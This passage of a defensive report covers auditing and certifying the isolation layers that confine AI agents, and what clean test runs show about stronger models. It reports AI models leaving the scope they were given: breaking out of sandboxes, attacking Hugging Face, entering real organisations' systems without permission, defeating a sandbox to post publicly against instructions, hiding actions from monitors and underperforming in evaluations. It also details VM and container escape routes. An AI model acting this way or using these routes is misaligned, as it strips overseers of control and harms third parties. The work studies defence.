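Certification bodies could restore the distinction between easier and harder attacks by adding finer steps at the bottom of the scale. At present, an attack that takes ten minutes and one that takes twenty hours both score 0 for time. The scale also gives little weight to money. Suppose one attack succeeds in nearly every $20 run of an agent, and another succeeds in only one run in a thousand, at an average cost of $20,000. With enough agents in parallel, both take less than a day and score 0 for time. A scale that included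 the cost of computing would show that the second is harder.

A new scale would still depend on the models available when it was set. Skilled people took years to get noticeably better at breaking software, so a table of human effort stayed roughly right for a long time. AI models can improve that much in months, as they did between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Several such improvements could happen before a two-year certificate expired. Certification bodies would need to revise the points often and reassess products each time.

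Laboratories could also use AI to look for the flaws they now miss. Paul Chichester of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to let products "be assured in a much more uniform way", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software* (2026). A laboratory could then certify, for example, that a product withstood a thousand runs of a named model on a given date. That claim would stay true, and a buyer could compare the named model with those attackers currently have. But the buyer still wouldn't know how the product would fare against a better model.

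## Auditing the isolation layers that confine AI agents

A company that runs AI agents could have its isolation layer tested this way, with a named model and a stated number of runs. The amount of code to test depends on how the layer separates the agent from the host, the machine it runs on.

### What each layer depends on

The table lists five kinds of isolation layer, roughly from the weakest separation to the strongest.

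| Layer | How it separates the agent | What the separation depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Runs the agent as an ordinary program but blocks many of its requests to the kernel | The rest of the host's kernel |
| Container | Gives the agent its own view of files, processes and the network | The host's kernel and the program that sets up the container |
| User-space kernel | Answers the agent's requests with a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The substitute kernel and the parts of the host's kernel that it uses |
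| Small virtual machine | Gives the agent its own kernel and a few simulated devices | The virtual machine monitor, the virtualisation code in the host's kernel, and the processor |
| Separate hardware | Gives the agent a machine of its own | The machine's firmware and every system it can reach over a network |

A process sandbox or a container depends on some part of the 2.8 million lines of Linux that OpenAI's scout agents picked out. The more requests it blocks, the smaller that part is. A browser's sandbox may block far more requests than an ordinary container, which would make it stronger.

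The best-known user-space kernel is gVisor, which Google released in 2018. Its substitute kernel, the Sentry, has its own memory management, file system and network code. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) explains that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the Sentry controls only the Sentry, which runs under restrictions. The Sentry is much smaller than Linux, but it grows as developers add more of Linux's functions. In September 2026, gVisor's developers announced that they had added several major kernel interfaces so that gVisor could run full Linux desktops.

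A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, called the guest. The virtual machine monitor provides the guest's disks, network cards and other devices. On Linux it usually works with KVM, the part of the host's kernel that lets a guest run directly on the processor. Firecracker, an open-source monitor from AWS, Amazon's cloud company, has only about 50,000 lines of code, according to the forum post *Dirty Frag*. QEMU, an older monitor, can simulate many more devices and is far larger.

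Wilhelm (2021), of Google Project Zero, wrote that most of the disclosed flaws in such systems, and all of the public exploits, affected QEMU. But a flaw in KVM is more valuable to an attacker. Operators can put a second sandbox around a virtual machine monitor. KVM runs inside the host's kernel, so an attacker who takes it over controls the whole host. Replacing QEMU with Firecracker, which also uses KVM, does little about flaws in KVM.

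Separate hardware avoids both problems because the agent shares no kernel or monitor with anything else. The network is still a possible escape route, and an agent that changed the machine's firmware could affect whoever used the machine next. Firmware can also contain old flaws, such as the 18-year-old one in EDK II.

### Why a kernel flaw matters more to a container

Suppose a company runs an AI agent and the invented message server in two containers on one machine. The containers share a kernel, so if the agent exploits a local privilege escalation flaw in it, the agent controls the machine and can read everyone's messages. If they ran in separate virtual machines, the same exploit would give the agent control only of its own guest. To reach the message server, it would need another flaw, in the virtual machine monitor or in KVM.

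A Linux flaw called Copy Fail had this effect on a large scale. According to its disclosure, *Copy Fail*, the flaw affected nearly every mainstream version of Linux since 2017, and an attacker needed only an ordinary user account. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, reports that Theori's AI system Xint Code found it in about an hour from a single prompt. Bugcrowd put sandboxes for AI-written code among the systems at highest risk, but listed Firecracker and gVisor as unaffected because they do not share the host's kernel. That reason is a little too simple for gVisor, whose Sentry runs on the host's kernel. gVisor avoids such a flaw only if the Sentry never passes on the requests that trigger it.

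*Dirty Frag* describes a test with another kernel flaw. The tester ran an exploit in a Firecracker virtual machine with an unpatched guest kernel, and gave it more privileges than a container in the same comparison had. The exploit worked inside the guest, but every attempt to reach the host failed. But the exploit was not designed to attack Firecracker, so the test shows only that a flaw in the guest's kernel is not enough to reach the host.

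Not every kernel flaw threatens a container, because the container may block access to the flawed feature. The number of flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited on a desktop system, 948, is therefore a poor estimate of how many could be exploited from inside a well-configured container. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, assessed 481 kernel flaws published in little over three weeks and concluded that, in general, none required an emergency update. A few were urgent for particular systems, including one that let a guest take control of its host on machines that use a certain AMD security feature.

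### What AI searches have found

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. The flaw let a hostile guest write to the host program's memory. They thought an attacker could easily use it to cause a crash, but the model could not produce a working exploit. They did not name the monitor because the flaw had not been fixed.

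The software in which Carlini and colleagues reported the flaw was probably Firecracker. On the day of their report, AWS announced a fix for an error of this kind in Firecracker and thanked Anthropic for reporting it (*CVE-2026-5747*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) includes the Firecracker flaw in its public list of finds, but Carlini and colleagues had not confirmed the match by July.

The Firecracker flaw affected only an optional way of connecting devices, in versions from 1.13.0 onwards. Running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel, and AWS said none of its services were affected. The finding is therefore weak evidence against Firecracker's default set-up.

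Writing a virtual machine monitor in a memory-safe language does not guarantee that it is free of memory errors. The monitor has to work with raw memory addresses because the hardware does, and Rust, the language of Firecracker, lets programmers do this in sections marked "unsafe". Carlini and colleagues traced the error they found to an operation of this kind. NVD's *CVE-2023-41051* records an earlier flaw in a Rust library that virtual machine monitors use to access a guest's memory. Auditors can start with the unsafe sections, which are usually a small part of the program.

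QEMU and KVM did worse in an authorised test in August. For Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an engineer asked GPT-5.6 Cyber to break out of a virtual machine on his own computer and read a file on the host. He reports three escapes:

1. The model used a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel. This attempt only froze the machine, but the engineer had no doubt that a revised version would have worked.
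2. After he installed all the updates for his version of Linux, the model escaped with flaws that developers had already fixed but whose fixes had not reached that version.
3. After he rebuilt QEMU and a related library from the latest source code, the model worked for about twelve hours and escaped with the help of several zero-days.

He then had the model attack Firecracker. It froze the machine again by exploiting kernel flaws that already had fixes, but it did not escape. He thinks it might have succeeded with more time. This was one test on one computer, with an older version of Linux and some processor defences turned off, so it can't show how often such attacks succeed. But one reliable escape shows that an up-to-date QEMU may not contain a model this strong.

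Other reported flaws affect more of the isolation layers. In May, *QEMU CXL Memory Corruption Vulnerability ("QEMUtiny")* (Sheffield, 2026) relayed a report of a QEMU flaw that the security company V12 said its tool had found autonomously. The flaw is in the simulation of a specialised memory device, so a virtual machine without that device should not be exposed. Anthropic's list includes a medium-severity flaw in runc, a program that sets up containers, which a hostile container image could use to write to the host's files. It also includes a critical memory error in a small runtime for WebAssembly, a format for running untrusted code inside another program.

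Mythos Preview also got past browser sandboxes. Carlini and colleagues describe an exploit that combined four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Outsiders could not check this in April because the browser makers had not yet fixed the flaws.

At the start of November, Anthropic's published list of finds included no flaws in gVisor, QEMU or Xen, another system for running virtual machines. But the list names a project only after the disclosure period ends, and most of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported were still unnamed. It also doesn't show which programs the models searched. gVisor has had flaws, including one from 2025 that let users read files they should not have had access to. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-2713* describes that flaw but doesn't indicate whether AI helped to find it.

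People have also found ways out of virtual machines, though few have been made public. Google runs an ongoing contest, kvmCTF, that pays $250,000 for an escape from a KVM guest to its host. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports on a flaw called Januscape, which gives a guest full control of the host. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*, its finder said he had used it in kvmCTF. *Dirty Frag* reports only one known public escape. Google had accepted 26 zero-day exploits in its Linux kernel contest in 2026 alone. This suggests that KVM is much harder to break than the kernel as a whole, though the contests may attract different numbers of people, and somebody with an escape might earn more by selling it secretly.

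### An audit in six steps

An operator could audit an isolation layer with AI as follows:

1. Set the scope. The operator lists all the code the agent can reach, with the exact versions and settings in use, and removes whatever the agent does not need. The Trail of Bits engineer had never heard of one of the libraries through which the model escaped.
2. Provide access. The auditing model gets the source code, spare machines, debuggers and memory-error detectors. The operator also puts a secret file on the host. If the model can report its contents, and a person confirms that it did not cheat, the layer has failed.
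3. Fix the budget in advance, and record every run and its cost, including runs that find nothing.
4. Plant flaws in a copy of the layer to measure the audit's recall.
5. Repair the real flaws, make sure the repairs reach the machines in use, and try the attacks again.
6. Repeat the audit with each important new model and after each major change to the layer.

The secret file on the host is an unusually good oracle because nobody intends a confined agent to read it, whereas developers may disagree about whether a program should let users delete each other's messages. The file reveals only complete escapes, though, so auditors still need memory-error detectors to find flaws that would be one step in an escape.

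Fixes can be slow to reach users even after developers have written them. The second Trail of Bits escape used flaws that developers had already fixed in the latest source code but that remained in the engineer's fully updated system. An audit of the latest source code would have missed those flaws.

### Measuring recall with planted flaws

If an audit finds nothing, the operator needs to know how likely the audit was to detect an existing flaw. Suppose a programmer outside the audit plants 20 flaws, and the model finds 16. Its measured recall is 80%, but with a sample of only 20, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

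If $\lambda$ is the number of real flaws to expect before the audit and $r$ is the recall, the number to expect after repair is

$$\lambda(1-r)$$

Suppose layers of this kind have three such flaws on average, scattered independently. The results for a strong and a weak audit are then:

| | Recall 80% | Recall 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the audit finds nothing | 9% | 74% |
| Flaws to expect after repair | 0.6 | 2.7 |
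| Chance that no flaw is left | 55% | 7% |

The weak audit is much more likely to produce a clean report, yet it leaves more than four times as many flaws.

The calculation depends on the planted flaws being as hard to find as the real ones. They are probably easier, because real flaws in a well-tested program have already survived other searches. If the model finds 80% of the planted flaws but only 20% of the real ones, 2.4 real flaws remain on average instead of 0.6. The organisers of DARPA's contest deliberately made some of their planted flaws easy to find. Recall measured on such flaws would be far too high for an isolation layer.

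Auditors can make the test harder by reverting old fixes, which puts real flaws back into the copy. The flaws in Firecracker, runc and KVM would be good candidates, as long as the model has not learned about them from published reports. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, a paper mentioned by TechRadar, tested public models in a similar way. Models such as GPT-5.5 rediscovered some of the flaws attributed to Mythos under controlled conditions. But somebody has already found each restored flaw, so the test can't measure recall on flaws that every searcher has missed.

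By November, outside companies had reviewed 6,376 findings from Anthropic's models and confirmed 94.2% of them. This rate does not measure recall, because a model that reported one real flaw and missed ninety-nine others would score 100%.

### Advantages of the auditor

An auditor can do several things that a confined agent can't easily do, most importantly fail repeatedly. The Trail of Bits engineer restarted his computer each time the model froze it. Suppose an exploit works 30% of the time and otherwise crashes the host. An auditor with ten attempts has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. A confined agent has a 30% chance on its first attempt, and a crash may lead its operators to investigate and shut it down.

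The auditor also doesn't need to hide. It can run a fuzzer for weeks or send millions of strange requests, whereas the same activity from a confined agent should set off an alarm. This difference helps only if the operators are watching and have decided beforehand how to respond to an alarm.

Like any defender, an auditor can also get a flaw repaired without exploiting it, and can block an attack that needs a chain of flaws by finding one of them and getting it repaired.

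gVisor, Firecracker, QEMU and KVM are all open source, so a confined agent may know much of their code from training or be able to download it. The auditor's main advantage over the agent is knowing the exact software versions and settings of the host. In the Trail of Bits test, the model started outside the virtual machine, which may have given it information that a confined agent would lack. The escapes therefore don't show that the same model could have broken out from inside without help.

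Confined agents have a large advantage in their numbers. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, report that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents. If it ran two million a day, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape within a year would be 52%. An audit of a few thousand runs could not directly detect so small a chance per run. Most of these agents are just doing their tasks, so the real chance may be far lower, but it could rise for all of them at once if training rewarded behaviour that led to escapes.

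### What an audit leaves out

A code audit can miss configuration mistakes. The Firecracker flaw affected only users who had turned on an option. According to Linux Pro Magazine, some Linux distributions give every local user access to KVM, and on those systems an ordinary user can also use Januscape to gain full control. AI agents left their test environments in several incidents in 2026, including one reported by SecurityWeek. Misconfiguration caused some of these incidents.

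An agent may also not need to break the isolation layer. Suppose a company puts an agent in a perfect virtual machine and gives it a password that lets it change the message server's code. The agent can then add a line that sends it everyone's messages while the isolation layer works as designed. Auditors would have to treat the password as part of the system and check what the agent could do with it.

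Network access causes similar problems. An agent that writes software often has to download packages, and every service it can reach has its own flaws. If the company lets the agent use an internal server, the agent's confinement depends partly on that server's security. Auditing the virtual machine monitor does not cover the server, which may have had far less testing.

Hardware is even harder to audit, because processor makers keep most of their designs secret. Some processor flaws let one program infer the contents of another's memory even when the software has no bugs. The model in the Trail of Bits test tried to exploit such flaws but could not do so reliably, even though the engineer had turned off the defences against them. That is mildly encouraging, but the test covered only one model and one type of processor. Giving an agent its own machine prevents it from reading other programs'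 data in this way, but costs much more.

Trail of Bits recommends giving an agent only the network access, credentials and features it needs, recording and monitoring what it does, limiting its running time, and using a fresh environment each time. Operators can take these measures without knowing which flaws remain. For example, a one-hour time limit would have stopped an attack that took twelve hours, unless the agent could save its progress outside the environment.

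## Whether tests with one agent hold for a stronger one

Suppose a company audits an isolation layer with the best available model, fixes the flaws it finds, and then sees no escapes in thousands of further runs. A few months later, it runs a stronger model in the same layer. The value of the earlier runs depends on how much they showed about the first model and how much the second model differs from it.

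### What clean runs prove

If an agent has a chance $p$ of escaping in each run, the chance of no escape in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ equals $3/n$, this comes to about 5%, so a higher $p$ would rarely produce a clean result. After $n$ clean runs, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the chance of escape per run is no more than about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1%, which allows up to 30 escapes in 30,000 later runs. The agent may have no way to escape, but 3,000 runs can't show that. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean runs. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only a 9% chance that the next 30,000 runs will all be clean.

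The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the company runs 30 tasks a hundred times each, and the agent does much the same thing each time it repeats a task, the company has in effect tested only about 30 cases, and the limit is close to 10%.

The testers also have to notice every escape. If they notice only a fifth of them, 3,000 apparently clean runs are still consistent with a 0.5% chance of escape per run, or 150 escapes in 30,000 runs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that models had been misbehaving on OpenAI's servers for two months before that, mostly without the company noticing.

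Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own tests that month and found three, dating back to April, in which its models had accessed real organisations' systems without permission, according to News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026). Two of the organisations had not known about the access. A random sample of 3,000 of these tests would have included none of the three about 94% of the time.

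Even if the testers miss nothing, the limit applies only to the same agent making the same effort in the same conditions. A clean record doesn't show whether the agent tried to escape and failed or never tried. Suppose an agent tries in one run out of a thousand and succeeds in a fifth of its attempts. It has a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without an escape. A successor with the same skill that tries in half of its runs would escape about 3,000 times in 30,000 runs, a hundred times the limit of 30.

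OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an evaluation of a model trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions told entrants to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post there. Earlier models had given up at this point, so their failure to escape reflected a lack of persistence and was hardly any evidence that the sandbox was secure.

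Auditors avoid this problem by telling the agent to escape, though a model could still hold back on purpose. News Anyway, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, reports that in adversarial settings the model can underperform in evaluations without testers noticing.

### The argument against weaker testers

A sceptic could argue that tests with a weaker agent put no limit on a stronger one:

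1. A clean test limits only the tested agent's chance of escape.
2. A stronger agent may be able to use a flaw that the tested agent would never have found, however often it tried.
3. The tested agent's runs would have been just as clean with or without such a flaw, so they are no evidence that the flaw is absent.
4. So no number of clean runs by the tested agent limits a stronger agent's chance of escape.

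Premise 1 is right about the formula but leaves out what the test shows about the layer. If a capable tester tried hard and failed to break the layer, it probably has few easy flaws. Later agents also can't exploit any flaw that the company repaired after an audit.

Some evidence supports premise 2. In Heelan's test on a known Linux flaw, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the flaw in all 100 runs, which limits its chance of finding it to about 3% per run, while o3's true rate was probably at least 3.5%. But a model with a 1% chance per run would also miss the flaw in all 100 runs 37% of the time, so the result doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could never have found it.

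The escapes of 2026 don't settle the question either. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributed the July escape to OpenAI being "maybe a little sloppy" with its tests, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said such tests belong on machines without an internet connection. If older models could also have escaped from that environment, the incident is weak evidence of how models differ. The model that spent an hour looking for a way to post on GitHub is a better example, because earlier models had faced the same obstacle.

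Premise 3 is true of a flaw that the tester could never find, but if the tester's chance of finding it is merely small, a long enough test provides some evidence. The sceptic is therefore right that clean runs by a weaker agent can't prove a limit for a stronger one, but they can still be useful evidence if the company knows roughly how much the two agents differ.

### From a tester to its successor

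In the two-searcher model, the tester is the old searcher and its successor is the new one. Suppose that for every flaw in the layer, the successor is at most $\lambda$ times as likely as the tester to escape through it in a given run. Then $n$ clean runs by the tester limit the successor's chance of escape per run to about

$$\frac{3\lambda}{n}$$

The table shows how much evidence 3,000 clean runs provide for different values of $\lambda$, and how many clean runs would be needed to keep the limit at 0.1%.

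| $\lambda$ | Limit per run | Escapes allowed in 30,000 runs | Clean runs for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 3,000 | 300,000 |

Estimates of $\lambda$ from past models differ greatly. OpenAI's two kernel scans give 2.4 to 5.7, while Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on known Firefox flaws gives about 90.

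These figures are averages, but the formula needs the largest ratio for any flaw in the layer. The average also rises as testing removes the flaws that the tester is good at finding. In the original two-searcher example, it rose from 1.1 to 39. A company that measures $\lambda$ on ordinary software and applies it to a well-tested isolation layer could therefore be far too optimistic.

### What could hold back a stronger agent

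A small, fixed body of code contains a limited number of flaws. If an isolation layer has four and the company repairs all four, even the strongest agent can't escape through that code. Cybernews quotes an OpenAI forecast that "within the next few years" frontier models will probably be able to find all the vulnerabilities in a software project. If that is right, a clean audit by such a model would also hold for later models.

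The company can't easily tell when the last flaw is gone, because an audit also finds nothing if the only flaw left is too hard for the model to find. A series of audits would be more informative. If three models, each much stronger than the last, find 12, 3 and 0 new flaws in unchanged code, there are probably few left. If they find 12, 15 and 20, each model is still finding many flaws that the previous one missed. A mathematical proof that the code meets its specification would hold against agents of any strength, but only if the specification is right and the processor works as assumed.

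Relying on a small body of code fails when developers change it, or when confinement depends on more software than the company thought. In September 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own containment. They found a flaw in Brotli, a common data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An audit of only the virtual machine monitor would have missed this flaw. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a vulnerability, but had not released a new version.

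A confined agent also has less time and information than an auditor. If the chance of escape is proportional to time, an agent 100 times as strong as the tester is as likely to escape in one hour as the tester was in 100 hours. A strict time limit can therefore offset a large $\lambda$, as long as agents can't pass their progress on to later runs. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, its own account of the September tests, reports that its agents communicated across isolated tasks and escaped from hardened virtual machines.

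A second layer of security can add much less protection against a stronger agent than against the one tested. Suppose an agent has to break two independent layers, and a company has tested each with 3,000 clean runs. The upper limit on the agent's chance of success is then 0.1% for each layer, or one in a million for both. Testing the two together would take three million clean runs to show this. But if the agent's successor is 100 times as likely to break each layer, its limit is 10% for each and 1% for both. The second layer therefore lowers the limit a thousandfold for the tested agent but only tenfold for its successor.

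The multiplication is wrong if a single flaw lets the agent through both layers. If the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding such a flaw in each run, the true risk is about a hundred times the calculated risk of one in a million. Two sandboxes that rely on the same host kernel have this weakness. SecurityWeek reports that on 19 July agents at OpenAI used a published kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of the host machine. A second container around the first would probably have helped little.

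If the company tests both layers with the same model, the model may also miss the same kind of mistake in each. Monitoring is a useful extra layer, but a strong agent may be able to defeat it too. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

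### Safety margins and expiry dates

Engineers test a lift with more weight than it will carry in use. Similarly, a company can give its tester more time, better tools and the source code. If it expects the next model to be up to ten times as likely to find any given flaw, it can require ten times as many runs that find nothing. To prepare for a model that can break the first layer of defence, it can also give the tester control of that layer and check whether the second holds.

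Giving a model more time may not show what a stronger model could do, because the weaker one may lack an idea the attack needs. In Google's Naptime experiment, for example, doubling GPT-4 Turbo's attempts from ten to twenty hardly raised its score on the harder tests. A company could check whether a tenfold margin is enough by giving an old model ten times the budget of its successor. If the old model still misses flaws that the successor finds, the margin is too small.

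The company can also state when the result stops applying. It might claim that the layer withstood 3,000 runs of a named model, and add that this claim lapses when a stronger model replaces that one. This fits *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which argues that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting, should be maintained throughout the system's life.

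A calendar date alone would be a poor choice, since only three months separated OpenAI's two kernel scans. The model's name isn't enough either, because further training or new tools can make a model stronger without changing its name. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, under that framework OpenAI reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and has to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

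Expiry dates leave a gap, because a new model must first run inside a layer that only weaker models have tested. Developers can narrow the gap by testing with checkpoints, which are copies of the new model saved during training. Suppose the new model will end up 100 times as good at escaping as the last one. With 30,000 clean runs by the old model, the limit for the finished new one is 1%. If developers instead do 3,000 clean runs at each of ten evenly spaced stages, each stage is about 1.6 times as strong as the one before, and the limit is about 0.16% at every step.

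This works only if the model's abilities grow steadily, because after a sudden jump between checkpoints, results from the earlier one might not hold for the later one. The tests are also risky, since a limit of 0.16% allows about five escapes in 3,000 runs, so developers need to run them where an escape would do little harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier models should train with no live internet access.

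### What laboratories claim about their models

Much of the early work on AI safety cases relied on inability, the claim that a model can't do serious harm even if it tries. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, list it as one of four kinds of argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how developers might support this claim with tests showing that a model stays below certain capability limits, without claiming that such a case would be sufficient or sound.

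*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, sets out how developers can argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. They identify cyberattacks through which the model could contribute to serious harm, choose test tasks that stand in for those attacks, specify how evaluators should run the tests, and use the results as evidence. Laying out the steps makes it easier to see which one a critic disputes. But the evidence covers only the model tested, so developers need new evidence for its successor.

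At some point, developers can no longer claim that a model is incapable. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI reached a similar point with GPT-6 Astra, which it says exceeds its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to News Anyway, a model at that level can develop working zero-day exploits against many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack when given a general goal. Developers of such a model can still argue that it can't escape a particular layer under stated conditions, but they need good tests of that layer.

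OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) links the safeguards a model needs to two capability levels, High and Critical. This gives developers a clear reason to strengthen safeguards when a model reaches a new level. But there is no level above Critical, so a safeguard that contained the first Critical model could fail against a much stronger one that crosses no new threshold.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company first wanted evidence from smaller training runs and evaluations, which meant drawing conclusions about a stronger model from weaker ones. The smaller runs could expose problems cheaply, but they could not show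 how the larger run's model would behave if its abilities grew unexpectedly.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases a "north star" and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

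The guidelines' advice on sandboxes most directly addresses the gap between the agent used for testing and a stronger successor. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should repeatedly attack their sandboxes with checkpoints from the training runs, attack every service the model could reach, and track whether models recognise that they are in a test. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't cover what evidence developers need before they deploy the finished model.

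OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each safety case, each with the power to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A veto can stop a run when the evidence is weak, but the managers are as uncertain about the next checkpoint as everyone else.

In September, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in its containment, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training on 1 October. The exercise was good evidence that the old containment was inadequate, but weaker evidence that the repaired version would hold for the models then in training. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and describes continuous attacks on its containment by its strongest models.

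On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry should show that its safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to set common benchmarks partly by perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers could use perplexity to judge when an old test no longer applies to a new model, whatever the model is called. But a model can become better at escaping without becoming much better at predicting text, for example if its developers train it to be more persistent. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which for isolation layers would have to include attempts to escape.
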